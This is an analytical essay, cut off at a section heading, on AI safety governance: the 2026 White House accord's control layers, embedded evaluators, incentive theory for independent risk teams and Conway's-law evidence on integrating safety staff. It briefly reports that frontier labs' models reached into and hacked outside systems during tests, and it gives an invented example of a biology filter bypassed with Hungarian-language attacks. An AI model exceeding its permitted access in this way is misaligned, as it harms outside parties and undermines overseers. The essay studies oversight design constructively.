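President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The document also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers from the signed text:

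1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into computer systems.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls are "operating as intended" and that any problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
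4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the people operating the controls and from the auditors and evaluators, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

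The accord has a single internal team where the IIA has two groups, and it counts the board as one of its four layers. By contrast, a four-line proposal for banks keeps risk management and internal audit separate and adds outside auditors and supervisors as the fourth line. Unlike the EU code, the accord does not make any particular executive responsible for the risks.

A more serious weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", which limits what both the internal team and the outside auditor check. The biology filter in the invented example was operating as intended, since it stopped nearly all the attacks its builders had thought of, but they had not thought of attacks in Hungarian. The accord's check is closer to an auditor's role under IEC 61508 than to an assessor's, because an assessor must also judge whether the safety requirements were good enough. Assurance under the EU code covers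 whether the company's risk management is adequate, which is harder to judge and more useful to know.

The signed accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

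So the auditors are due a month before the standards they will check companies against. That could be an advantage if the companies let them comment on drafts, as assessors of process plants review a design before construction. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates.

### Whether the internal team is a second or a third line

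The accord's internal team could be either a second or a third line, depending on whom it answers to in practice. The wording gives some support to each reading. The board committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors and evaluators", and the internal team is the obvious candidate for the internal auditors. It also checks controls that other people operate, as auditors do. But it has to ensure that problems get fixed. If that means pressing the engineers until they fix the filter, it is normal audit work. If it means designing the fix or ordering a delay, it is management's job. The December commitments, in Stan's account, describe a team that will "monitor model safety", which sounds like second-line work.

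Whether the team is a second or third line depends more on whether an executive stands between it and the board committee than on whether it reports to that committee, because the people who operate the controls also report there, and they are not auditors. If the chief executive appoints the team's leader, sets the leader's pay and reads the reports before the directors do, the team is a second line, even if its leader presents to the committee every quarter. If the committee appoints the leader, approves the budget and can hear from the leader with no executives in the room, the team is a third line, as long as it doesn't also build or run the controls. The four layers require neither arrangement, so each company can choose.

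Many companies will probably choose a second line, if only because the December announcement gave them just 28 days to form a team. Recruiting a head of internal audit and agreeing on new reporting lines takes longer than that, and giving the job to the existing safety or risk team is much quicker. A company that did so would satisfy the accord without having any internal auditors. The outside auditor would then be the only check on the risk team below board level, and the accord's third layer does not give that auditor a right to see past records. Without them, the invented company's auditors would never have noticed the lowered pass marks.

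The table compares the accord with the IIA's 2020 paper and the EU code. None of the three gives the checkers the power to stop a release, and the company they check generally funds them.

| | IIA model (2020) | EU code (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Risk and compliance specialists, then internal auditors; outside auditors can add assurance | An executive who does not run research or products, then internal auditors or an equivalent; outside evaluators for most new models with systemic risk | One internal team and one outside auditor or evaluator |
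| Who pays the checker | The company; the board approves the auditors' budget | The company; its leaders must ensure that checkers have enough resources, and outside evaluators must not depend on it financially | The company, in practice; the four layers include no rule about pay or budget |
| Who receives the report | Management hears from the specialists, the board from the auditors | The board or another independent body; the AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model | An independent committee of the board |
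| Who can stop a release | Management, or the board above it | Management or the board, under the company's own risk limits; since August 2026, also the Commission | Management or the board |

For the code, the table shows the arrangement that counts as sufficient, which companies may depart from.

### Defenders and critics of the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but no one announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to examine them. This is the usual case for relying on insiders, and it has some merit. But outsiders also struggle because companies restrict what they can see, which the accord could have addressed. His argument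 also seems inconsistent with the promise six companies made that day to hire outside auditors.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as a success and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

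Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono wrote the piece, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach. Pascal told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the developers make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. Two weeks before the accord, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Karpf was responding to Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning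 the race and preparing to go public.

On the day of the signing, the critics gained some new evidence when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, but they had no one above the executives who would listen. The accord's board committee could fill that role, but only if warnings reach it before a launch and the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

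Pascal is right that nothing in the four layers reduces what a company loses by delaying a release. The accord may still do some good, because it is specific enough for people to notice a broken promise. On January 1, 2027, a reporter can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The reporter may not learn much more, since none of the December commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

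### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a closer kind of outside check. It called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process that produces them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not anyone else followed, and cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff as a precedent.

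Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law. The others are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself, and slower development overall. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This overstates the accord, which calls for an outside auditor but not for companies to give the auditor a desk, a staff login or any continuing presence.

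The proposal would address several of Schuett's worries about outside auditors. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the kind of sensitive evidence that METR did not inspect when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and would be present when engineers chose the training data. The evaluator would work for an outside employer but still have much of the daily contact that supporters of integration want.

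Evaluators who have daily contact with the engineers for a year may come to see things their way, which is how capture tends to happen. Rotating the evaluators would help, but new evaluators would know less about the company. Evaluators also risk reviewing their own work if the company adopts changes they suggested to the training process.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect because bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is a private nonprofit and Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic could end the arrangement or narrow METR's access after an unwelcome report. A law of the kind Amodei proposes could remove that choice. It would need to specify who pays the evaluators, who may dismiss them, and whether they can report a finding to the government without asking the company first.

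## The case for independence: incentives, information and second checks

The EU code and the White House accord both assume that somebody other than the builders should check a model. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Companies reward builders for shipping.
2. Safety is harder to measure than speed.
3. People judge their own work kindly.
4. A board that hears only from management cannot oversee management.

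If all four are true, builders will put too little effort into safety and overrate what they have built, and the directors who could correct them will hear only management's side. The proposed remedy is a checker whose pay, budget and career depend on someone else. A company can have some of these problems without the others. For example, engineers on flat salaries may still overrate a filter they built.

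### Rewarding what a company can measure

Rewards for shipping would do little harm if companies could reward safety just as precisely. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyze what happens when employers can measure some tasks better than others, using teachers' pay as one example. Paying teachers for test scores encourages them to drill the basic skills that tests cover and to neglect curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave students the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

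In their economic model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so spending time on one makes it harder to spend time on the others. Suppose an engineer's two tasks are speeding up a launch, which the company can measure, and looking for ways around a safety filter, which it can't. Let B₁ be the value to the company of another hour on speed, B₂ the value of another hour on safety, and d the hours of safety work that each extra hour on speed displaces. The best bonus rate for speed is B₁ − dB₂, divided by a factor that grows with the noise in the measurements and the worker's dislike of risk. If an hour on speed is worth $100, an hour on safety is worth $150 and d is 0.6, the numerator is $10. If d is 0.8, the numerator is −$20, and the company should pay no bonus for speed.

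Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point for a fixed wage, so the engineer may still do some safety work without a bonus. But if an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, any bonus for speed will draw all the engineer's time away from safety. The best contract therefore pays a flat wage when the unmeasured task is essential.

A company can also split the job between two workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do those that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. This is the formal case for safety staff whose pay does not depend on the launch date. It holds even when the two workers have identical abilities and tastes, so it does not assume that engineers are careless or safety staff unusually principled.

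The theory also gives a reason not to have two teams do exactly the same work. In the model, two workers should never share responsibility for one task, because the company would have to compensate both for bearing the same risk. A risk team that only reran the builders' tests would come close to breaking this rule, but a team that searched for what the builders missed would be doing a different task.

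Giving development and safety to different people works less well when safety depends on how developers do their ordinary work. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that maintaining quality and producing output "cannot always be separated". An engineer who chooses training data also affects how safe the model is, and an evaluator who tests the model later cannot redo that choice. For work like this, the company would have to reward speed less. That is hard when employees own shares, because they gain from a successful launch whatever their bonus scheme.

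So the theory supports separate pay for safety staff, but it also supports changing how builders are paid, which requires no new department. The theory assumes the first two premises, and how far they hold at a particular AI developer depends on its bonuses, promotions and shares.

### Self-review and the uninformed board

Flat pay would not stop people from judging their own work kindly. The researchers in the invented biology example probably pictured the same attacker when they built the filter and when they tested it. Experiments with auditors have tried to measure how much a stake in the result distorts judgment. But even someone with no stake may fail to imagine the attack that a stranger would try, so the remedy is to have someone else do the testing.

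The board has the right to decide but often lacks the knowledge to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior becomes informed about the options with probability E, and a subordinate with probability e. The superior chooses the option she prefers if she is informed, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse.

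Suppose that directors understand one release in ten well enough to judge it, and managers understand nine in ten. In practice, the directors then decide 10 percent of releases and the managers 81 percent, while nobody knows enough to propose anything for the other 9 percent. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to lose more control when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent, and an AI developer's directors may well face both conditions before a launch. Aghion and Tirole also note that directors who wait for a company's annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

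An independent adviser can raise E without the directors having to become engineers. This requires a reporting line that brings the adviser's findings to the board before management can soften them.

### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral evaluator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two people with opposite tasks, like the prosecutor and defense lawyer in a court, instead of one neutral evaluator. For a release, one person would look for the benefits and the other for the dangers. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes and extends the model.

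Suppose a developer can loosen a model's restrictions, release it as planned or hold it back. Evidence that the model is safe and useful favors loosening the restrictions, and evidence of danger favors holding it back. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the developer keeps to the plan. The developer knows which decision it made but cannot verify how hard anyone searched for evidence, so it pays a bonus only when the evidence changes the plan.

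When a single evaluator looks for evidence both for and against a model's safety, the two kinds of evidence cancel out. An evaluator who finds a serious danger and then a strong argument that the model is safe leaves the company with its original plan, and earns the same as one who did no work.

In an invented example, each search takes $10,000 worth of effort and has a 30 percent chance of finding something. For a neutral evaluator who has searched one side, searching the other has a 21 percent chance of earning the bonus and a 9 percent chance of losing one already earned. The net gain is 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $83,000 to make the second search worthwhile, and the evaluator's expected pay is $35,000 for $20,000 worth of effort. An advocate never risks losing a bonus by searching. Each advocate therefore needs a bonus of only about $48,000 and expects to earn $10,000,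 so the two together cost $20,000. If each search had a 50 percent or higher chance of success, no bonus would persuade the neutral evaluator to do both.

Beniers and colleagues argue that advocates should often search one after the other, as when a spending ministry makes the case for its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The second advocate's bonus can then depend on what the first one found, which keeps the cost down. But taking turns either delays the decision or leaves each side less time to search. At an AI developer, the risk team could try to break the safety case after the builders present it, but it could not search for long if it had only twelve days.

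A company should hesitate before copying the bonuses. In the version by Beniers and colleagues, nobody can forge or conceal evidence. In practice, a risk team that earned a bonus for every postponed launch would have a reason to exaggerate, and safety tests leave plenty of room for interpretation. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. A company could therefore staff its risk team with people who already worry about AI and pay them a flat salary instead. The builders' managers must not control the risk team's promotions, because its members' careers could then suffer when they win an argument.

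Opposed advocates can also search less hard for evidence when they investigate the same question. *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) studies interest groups that can hide evidence but not fake it. If only one group investigates a question and reports nothing, the decision-maker suspects that it found something unfavorable, so the group has a strong reason to look for evidence. When two opposed groups investigate, silence is harder to interpret, and both may search less. If the builders and the risk team both test a model's biology skills, the board should see which tests each team ran, including those that found nothing, because otherwise neither team may feel much pressure to run the difficult ones.

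### What a second check adds

If these arguments are right, a second check will find faults that the builders missed. How much it helps depends on how many faults it can detect and on whether the builders change their behavior. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a model has 100 faults and the builders catch 80. With no second check, the other 20 go uncaught. Now add a risk team that catches 60 percent of the faults it can see. If it can see all 20, it catches 12 and 8 go uncaught. If it can see only 10, it catches 6 and 14 go uncaught.

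The builders may also be less careful because they know that somebody will check their work. If they catch only 60 of 100 faults, 40 are left for the risk team to find.

| | Faults that slip through if the risk team can see all missed faults | Faults that slip through if it can see half |
|---|---|---|
| Builders still catch 80% | 8% | 14% |
| Builders relax and catch 60% | 16% | 28% |

The last figure, 28 percent, is worse than the 20 percent with no second check, so paying for a risk team has made the company's model more dangerous.

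In this example, access matters more than skill. A perfect risk team that could see only half of the missed faults would let 10 percent of all faults through, while a mediocre team that could see all of them would let 8 percent through. Access also protects against builders becoming less careful. The second check does net harm only if the builders' catch rate falls below 50 percent when the risk team sees everything, or below about 71 percent when it sees half.

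The table assumes that the company fixes every fault the risk team finds. If the team sees everything but managers ignore half of its findings, 14 percent of faults go unfixed, the same share as if the team could not see half of the faults. Access therefore does little good unless somebody with the power to delay a release acts on the findings.

The example also treats all faults as equally serious. If the hidden half includes a fault that helps someone grow a pathogen, the percentages make the situation look better than it is.

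### Shared blind spots

A checker may be unable to see a fault even when nobody is hiding it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. One reason, he writes in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), is that a single cause can defeat all the safeguards at once. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, which was destroyed in an accident.

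An extra safeguard can also introduce a new way to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's point with aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each extra guard makes it more likely that one of them works for the terrorists, and each extra evaluator at an AI developer might make it more likely that one of them steals the model's weights.

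In Norman's example, "independent" has its engineering sense, not the one used in company rules. Two checks are independent in this sense if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. A risk team may report straight to the board and still lack this independence if it runs the builders' test suite, reads the same papers and thinks of the same attacks.

A risk team needs its own budget to overcome shared blind spots. With one, it can write its own tests, pay for the computing power to run them and hire people with different backgrounds. In the biology example, the risk team exposed the filter's weakness by writing its own attacks. Some blind spots will remain, since nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model learned from the same small field.

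### Relaxed builders

Sagan's second warning is that people make less effort when they know others are doing the same job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out Sagan's illustrative numbers. One guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two are 84 percent effective together, five are 56 percent effective, and six provide no protection.

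Bunn shows how much this depends on the assumptions. If each added guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent and never collapses. Extra colleagues may even increase effort, because guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned say they would run. A lone safety researcher who expects to lose every argument may similarly give up. Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects are. But one extra guard helps even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers, so those numbers are a stronger reason to avoid a fifth check than a second.

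Norman suspects that this kind of relaxation contributed to the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently happened because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman's explanation is a guess, since they may instead have missed the fault because none of them was looking at the switches.

Builders might also take larger risks because there is a second check, as drivers with seat belts may drive faster. This is Sagan's third warning. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, such overconfidence left the system in a critical state where an infiltrator could easily do serious damage, though overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire. A developer might similarly attempt a more dangerous release because it trusts the risk team, and whether the release did harm would then depend entirely on what that team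 missed.

The best reply to the worry that builders will relax is that a second check can also measure how careful they are. In the example, a risk team that sees everything finds 12 faults when the builders are careful and 24 when they relax. If that count goes to the people who set the builders' pay, they can pay less for careless work, and the company gains a rough measure of care, which it previously could not reward. This requires a reporting line that the builders' managers do not control.

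If the second check finds more faults in a new model, the builders may have relaxed or the model may have more faults. Bunn's proposal for testing guards suggests a way to tell. Bunn wanted mock attacks to measure how effectiveness changes with the size of the guard force. Independent teams would design the attacks, because guards would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Similarly, an AI developer could plant twenty known flaws in a test version of a model and see how many the builders find.

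Counting faults also gives the builders a reason to hide them. The risk team would therefore need direct access to the training records and raw test results, not just those the builders choose to share.

The checks can become too burdensome. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that stop them from getting work done, for example by propping open locked doors. Engineers who wait three weeks for an answer from the risk team will probably start describing large changes as small ones. Giving the team a large enough budget to answer quickly would remove much of the temptation.

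### Collusion between builders and checkers

The builders and the risk team may also collude at the company's expense. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an economic analysis, shows how such coalitions can reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. A research lead can win over an evaluator without a bribe, by offering to recommend them for promotion or to give them a job on the better-paid team next year.

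*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports a finding from one who agrees in advance not to look. A risk team could misreport by calling a successful jailbreak "minor", or it could agree not to test the model in Hungarian. An agreement not to look is harder to detect because it leaves no bad result in the files, but internal auditors might still notice that the test plan has become shorter with every release.

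The company can try to offer the evaluator more for reporting a fault than the builders would offer for hiding it. If hiding a fault would save a research lead's $50,000 bonus, reporting it must be worth more than that to the evaluator. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains why this is expensive in Tirole's model. Rewards for bad news make the supervisor's income depend partly on luck, and a supervisor who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

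Limiting what the builders can offer evaluators is often cheaper. The board or its risk committee, rather than the research executives, could decide evaluators' pay and promotions. The company could also make evaluators wait a year before joining a team whose work they have checked. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider such restrictions sensible when performance is hard to measure, and suggest that this explains much of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

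Controlling evaluators' pay and careers addresses bargains, but it does less about capture, which can happen without any bargain. Rotating evaluators is a better remedy for capture.

### A veto without information

A chief risk officer's power to veto a model's release changes little if the officer relies on the builders' summary of the model. The builders then have real authority over the release, as managers do in Aghion and Tirole's argument about boards.

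One reply is to give the officer the right to read the raw transcripts, test the model for long enough to understand it and follow the project from the beginning. Using these rights takes staff and computing power, so the officer also needs a budget.

Another reply questions an assumption in the theory. Aghion and Tirole's superior accepts proposals she does not understand because the subordinate's favorite project is still worth something to her on average. This is reasonable for most business decisions, but a release that might cause mass harm could be worth less than nothing. An officer who does not understand such a release should refuse it, which gives the builders a reason to explain it. The power to halt a release is therefore more useful if the rules forbid any release until somebody has shown it to be safe. The chief executive must also not be free to cut the officer's pay for refusing.

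A stronger checker can discourage effort by the people it checks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate benefits from finding a good project only if the superior does not overrule it. If the chance that the superior is informed rises from 10 to 50 percent, the subordinate's reward for extra effort falls by almost half. Builders who expect the risk team to replace their safeguards may put less work into inventing them.

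Builders may also share less with a safety function that can overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates can share less information with a superior who has this power when their goals differ enough, though the same power can encourage communication when their goals are close. Written access rights can recover some of the lost information, since a company can order its builders to hand over every transcript, but it can't order an engineer to mention informally to the chief risk officer that a filter was rushed.

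## The case for integration: Conway's law and its tests

Safety staff who sit with the engineers might hear over lunch that a filter was rushed, without needing a written right of access. Supporters of integration expect such contact to matter even more at the start of a project, when engineers are still deciding what to build. This expectation rests on Conway's law, which researchers have tested far more often than the three lines model.

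### Conway's argument

*How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) argues that a map of the connections between a system's parts will match a map of the communication between the people or groups who designed them. For two parts to work together, their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface, meaning the terms on which one part connects to the other. If two parts have no connection, their designers had nothing to agree on. Where one group designed several parts, the map of the organization is a simplified copy of the map of the system.

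One of Conway's examples is a research firm that had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. The firm put five people on the COBOL compiler and three on the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler ran in three.

The argument has practical consequences because a company has to divide its people into teams before it knows which design is best. Afterward, it cannot easily pursue a design that requires cooperation between teams that never talk. Each further delegation narrows the options again. Conway concludes that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

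The *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because Conway had not proved his thesis. The objection has merit. Conway puts the word "proof" in quotation marks and concedes in a note that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If any working connection counts as evidence that the designers communicated, no product could refute the law. Programmers also routinely connect their work to software written by people they have never met, using only the manual.

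The same note offers another reading, which is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. On this reading, a design group almost never compromises its design to suit another group unless it has to. For example, a data team that wants its model to be good at biology would not drop useful papers to reassure a colleague in another department unless someone forced it to.

### How safety could end up bolted on

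Suppose a developer asks its safety team to review each model in the month before release. By then, other groups have chosen the training data and which behavior to reward during training, and have used most of the computing budget. The safety team finds that the model contains too much information about pathogens. It could ask for a new model trained without certain papers, but that would reopen decisions that everyone else regards as finished. Conway observes that voluntarily abandoning a creation is "painful and expensive".

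The team can still add safeguards between the model and its customers, so it filters prompts and answers, gives the model some extra training in refusing, and writes rules about who may use the model and for what. The company ends up with a model from one group and safeguards from another, connected mostly through a narrow interface of text inputs and outputs.

In this story, the safety team arrived late and did not talk to the builders, but Conway's law concerns only the lack of communication. A safety team that joined in the last month and talked to the builders all day would still find the papers in the model. Lateness could therefore produce bolted-on safety even if Conway's law were false.

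The law also does not imply that separate safeguards will be weak. Engineers often separate safeguards on purpose. For example, a chemical plant's emergency shutdown should not depend on the same wiring as the controls, because it has to work when they fail. A company can also update a separate filter to block a new jailbreak much faster than it can retrain the model. Separate safeguards are weak against dangers they cannot address from outside the system. Studies of organizations cannot establish whether language models have such dangers, because that depends on the technology.

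### The same product from two kinds of organization

If designs copy organizations, two very different organizations should design the same product differently. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested this with software in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*. They compared open-source programs, usually written by many scattered contributors, with programs of the same kind written by small teams that mostly worked in one place.

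Their measure, propagation cost, is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. Suppose a program has three files, where A uses B and B uses C. A change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect two, and a change to A only A itself. The average is two files out of three, so the propagation cost is 67 percent. A low figure means the program is modular, so people can change one part without disturbing the rest.

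| Product | Propagation cost, loosely knit organization | Propagation cost, tightly knit organization |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer match in size | Linux (another version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
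| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

For all five kinds of product, the tightly knit team's program had the higher propagation cost, by a factor of two to six. If the type of organization made no difference, all five comparisons would match the prediction only about 3 percent of the time.

Gnumeric, an apparent exception, was open source but had something close to a small team. Its records show that one person made almost 40 percent of the changes and four people made about 70 percent. At Apache, an open-source web server with a very low propagation cost, the busiest contributor made less than 7 percent. Gnumeric's design also resembled a small team's work, with a propagation cost more than twice that of any other open-source program in the sample.

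MacCormack and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit two explanations. Programmers who share an office may write code whose parts depend heavily on each other because they can easily ask colleagues how other parts work, much as Conway would expect. Or the leaders of open-source projects may deliberately choose a modular design because few volunteers will contribute to a program they must understand as a whole. The organizations also differed in their goals, lines of authority and locations, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

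If sharing an office does make the parts of a design more interdependent, safety staff who join the builders will probably produce safeguards that are closely tied to the rest of the model. These would be hard for an attacker to remove, but also hard for the company to test separately, and an engineer who changed something else could damage them without noticing. MacCormack and colleagues did not measure whether the more interdependent programs worked better or worse, so their comparison does not show whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

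### Organization and faults in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail, using facts about the people who had worked on them. Vista consisted of 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) built from more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary, the researchers counted the engineers who had edited it, those who had since left the company, and the edits. Five more measures captured how widely the work was spread across Microsoft's hierarchy and whether one part of the hierarchy clearly owned the code.

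They fitted a formula to two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the others would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 percent of the binaries that the formula flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84 percent of all the failure-prone ones. Formulas based on more traditional measures did worse. Across the whole system, the corresponding figures were 74 and 63 percent for the number of bugs found before release, and 79 and 80 percent for a formula based on how much the code had changed.

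These are good predictions, but they do not show that organization caused the failures. Managers may put more engineers on the hardest parts of a system, and those parts would fail more often anyway. One of the eight measures, the number of edits, is also a weak measure of organization, and the rival formula based on code changes included it too.

A second test only partly reproduced the advantage of organizational measures over other predictors. Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, applied the method to 4,855 functions, or small units of code, from a large database product. Organizational measures again predicted defects better than measures of code change did, but not as well as bugs found before release. The researchers confirmed four of the individual organizational measures as signs of defects.

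Physical distance seems to matter less than the theory might suggest. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared Windows Vista components built by teams in one place with those built by teams spread over several. They found a negligible difference in failures, which shrank further when they accounted for the number of developers. They suggest that Microsoft's development process may have made up for the distance. Safety staff may therefore not need to sit next to the builders, provided they take part in the same work.

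The Vista results are better evidence for clear responsibility than for integration. Nagappan and colleagues expected code to be worse when several departments each made more than a tenth of the edits. A safety engineer who reports to a separate head of safety and rewrites much of the builders' code could add another department to that count. If the builders designed the safeguards themselves, responsibility would stay in one place, but they would have a stake in finding that the safeguards worked.

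### The exceptions

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the structure of organizations matches that of their products, in industries from aircraft to banking. Of the 50 studies that looked for a match in firms and industries, 70 percent found a strong one, 22 percent a partial one and 8 percent none. So the pattern is common, but the review does not settle whether companies copy their organization into the product or reorganize to suit a product they already have.

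By contrast, 10 of the 18 studies that looked for a match in open collaborative projects, most of which write software, found none between the connections among parts and the ties among the people who worked on them. Contributors could work without such ties because they could learn what they needed by reading the code, changing it and seeing what happened. This result is compatible with the comparison of open-source and commercial programs, which concerned how modular whole programs were.

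This counts against Conway's original argument, since it means that parts can fit together even if their designers never spoke. It also suggests a low-effort form of integration, in which safety staff get full access to the training code and logs and coordinate with the builders through them. But Colfer and Baldwin explain that the method requires work that is easy to understand and quick to test. An engineer can test a small code change in minutes, whereas the effect of a change in training data may appear only after weeks of training.

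Another 64 studies of firms and industries examined whether a match is good for performance. Some of them count under more than one heading:

| Organization and product | Studies in which it performed well | Studies in which it performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 21 | 6 |
| Partly match | 20 | 0 |
| Do not match | 13 | 10 |

The ten failures without a match all occurred because the companies had divided work into separate modules before they understood how the parts affected each other. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers and left it to design them. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the design worked.

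An AI developer that asks a separate team for "a biology filter" could make Chrysler's first mistake, because nobody can yet completely specify how training choices affect what a model will do. Nearly all the work at frontier AI developers is innovative, and *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign? (2017)* adds that innovative work increases the mismatch between product and organization because engineers focus on the wrong technical connections.

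A close match between a company's organization and its product can also do harm. In five of the studies, firms organized around their current product failed to respond to new designs that cut across their departments. Some companies avoided this problem by designing products that did not mirror their own structure. After outside programmers rejected the code of Netscape's Mozilla browser as too complex, a close-knit team at Netscape redesigned it to be more modular, although Conway's law predicts that such a team will produce a less modular design.

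The partly matched firms are the most relevant to safety teams. Many kept their tasks separate but made sure that some people understood far more of the system than the part they worked on. All 20 studies of partly matched firms reported good performance, although Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers tend to study successful companies. A safety team organized on this principle would learn how the builders choose data and run training without taking over either job.

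None of these researchers measured safety teams in AI companies. Their evidence makes it plausible that a safety team with few contacts would produce separate safeguards, and that this separation would cause problems if the company misjudged how the parts interact. It doesn't show how much safer a model would be if the team joined earlier.

### Where Leveson would put system safety

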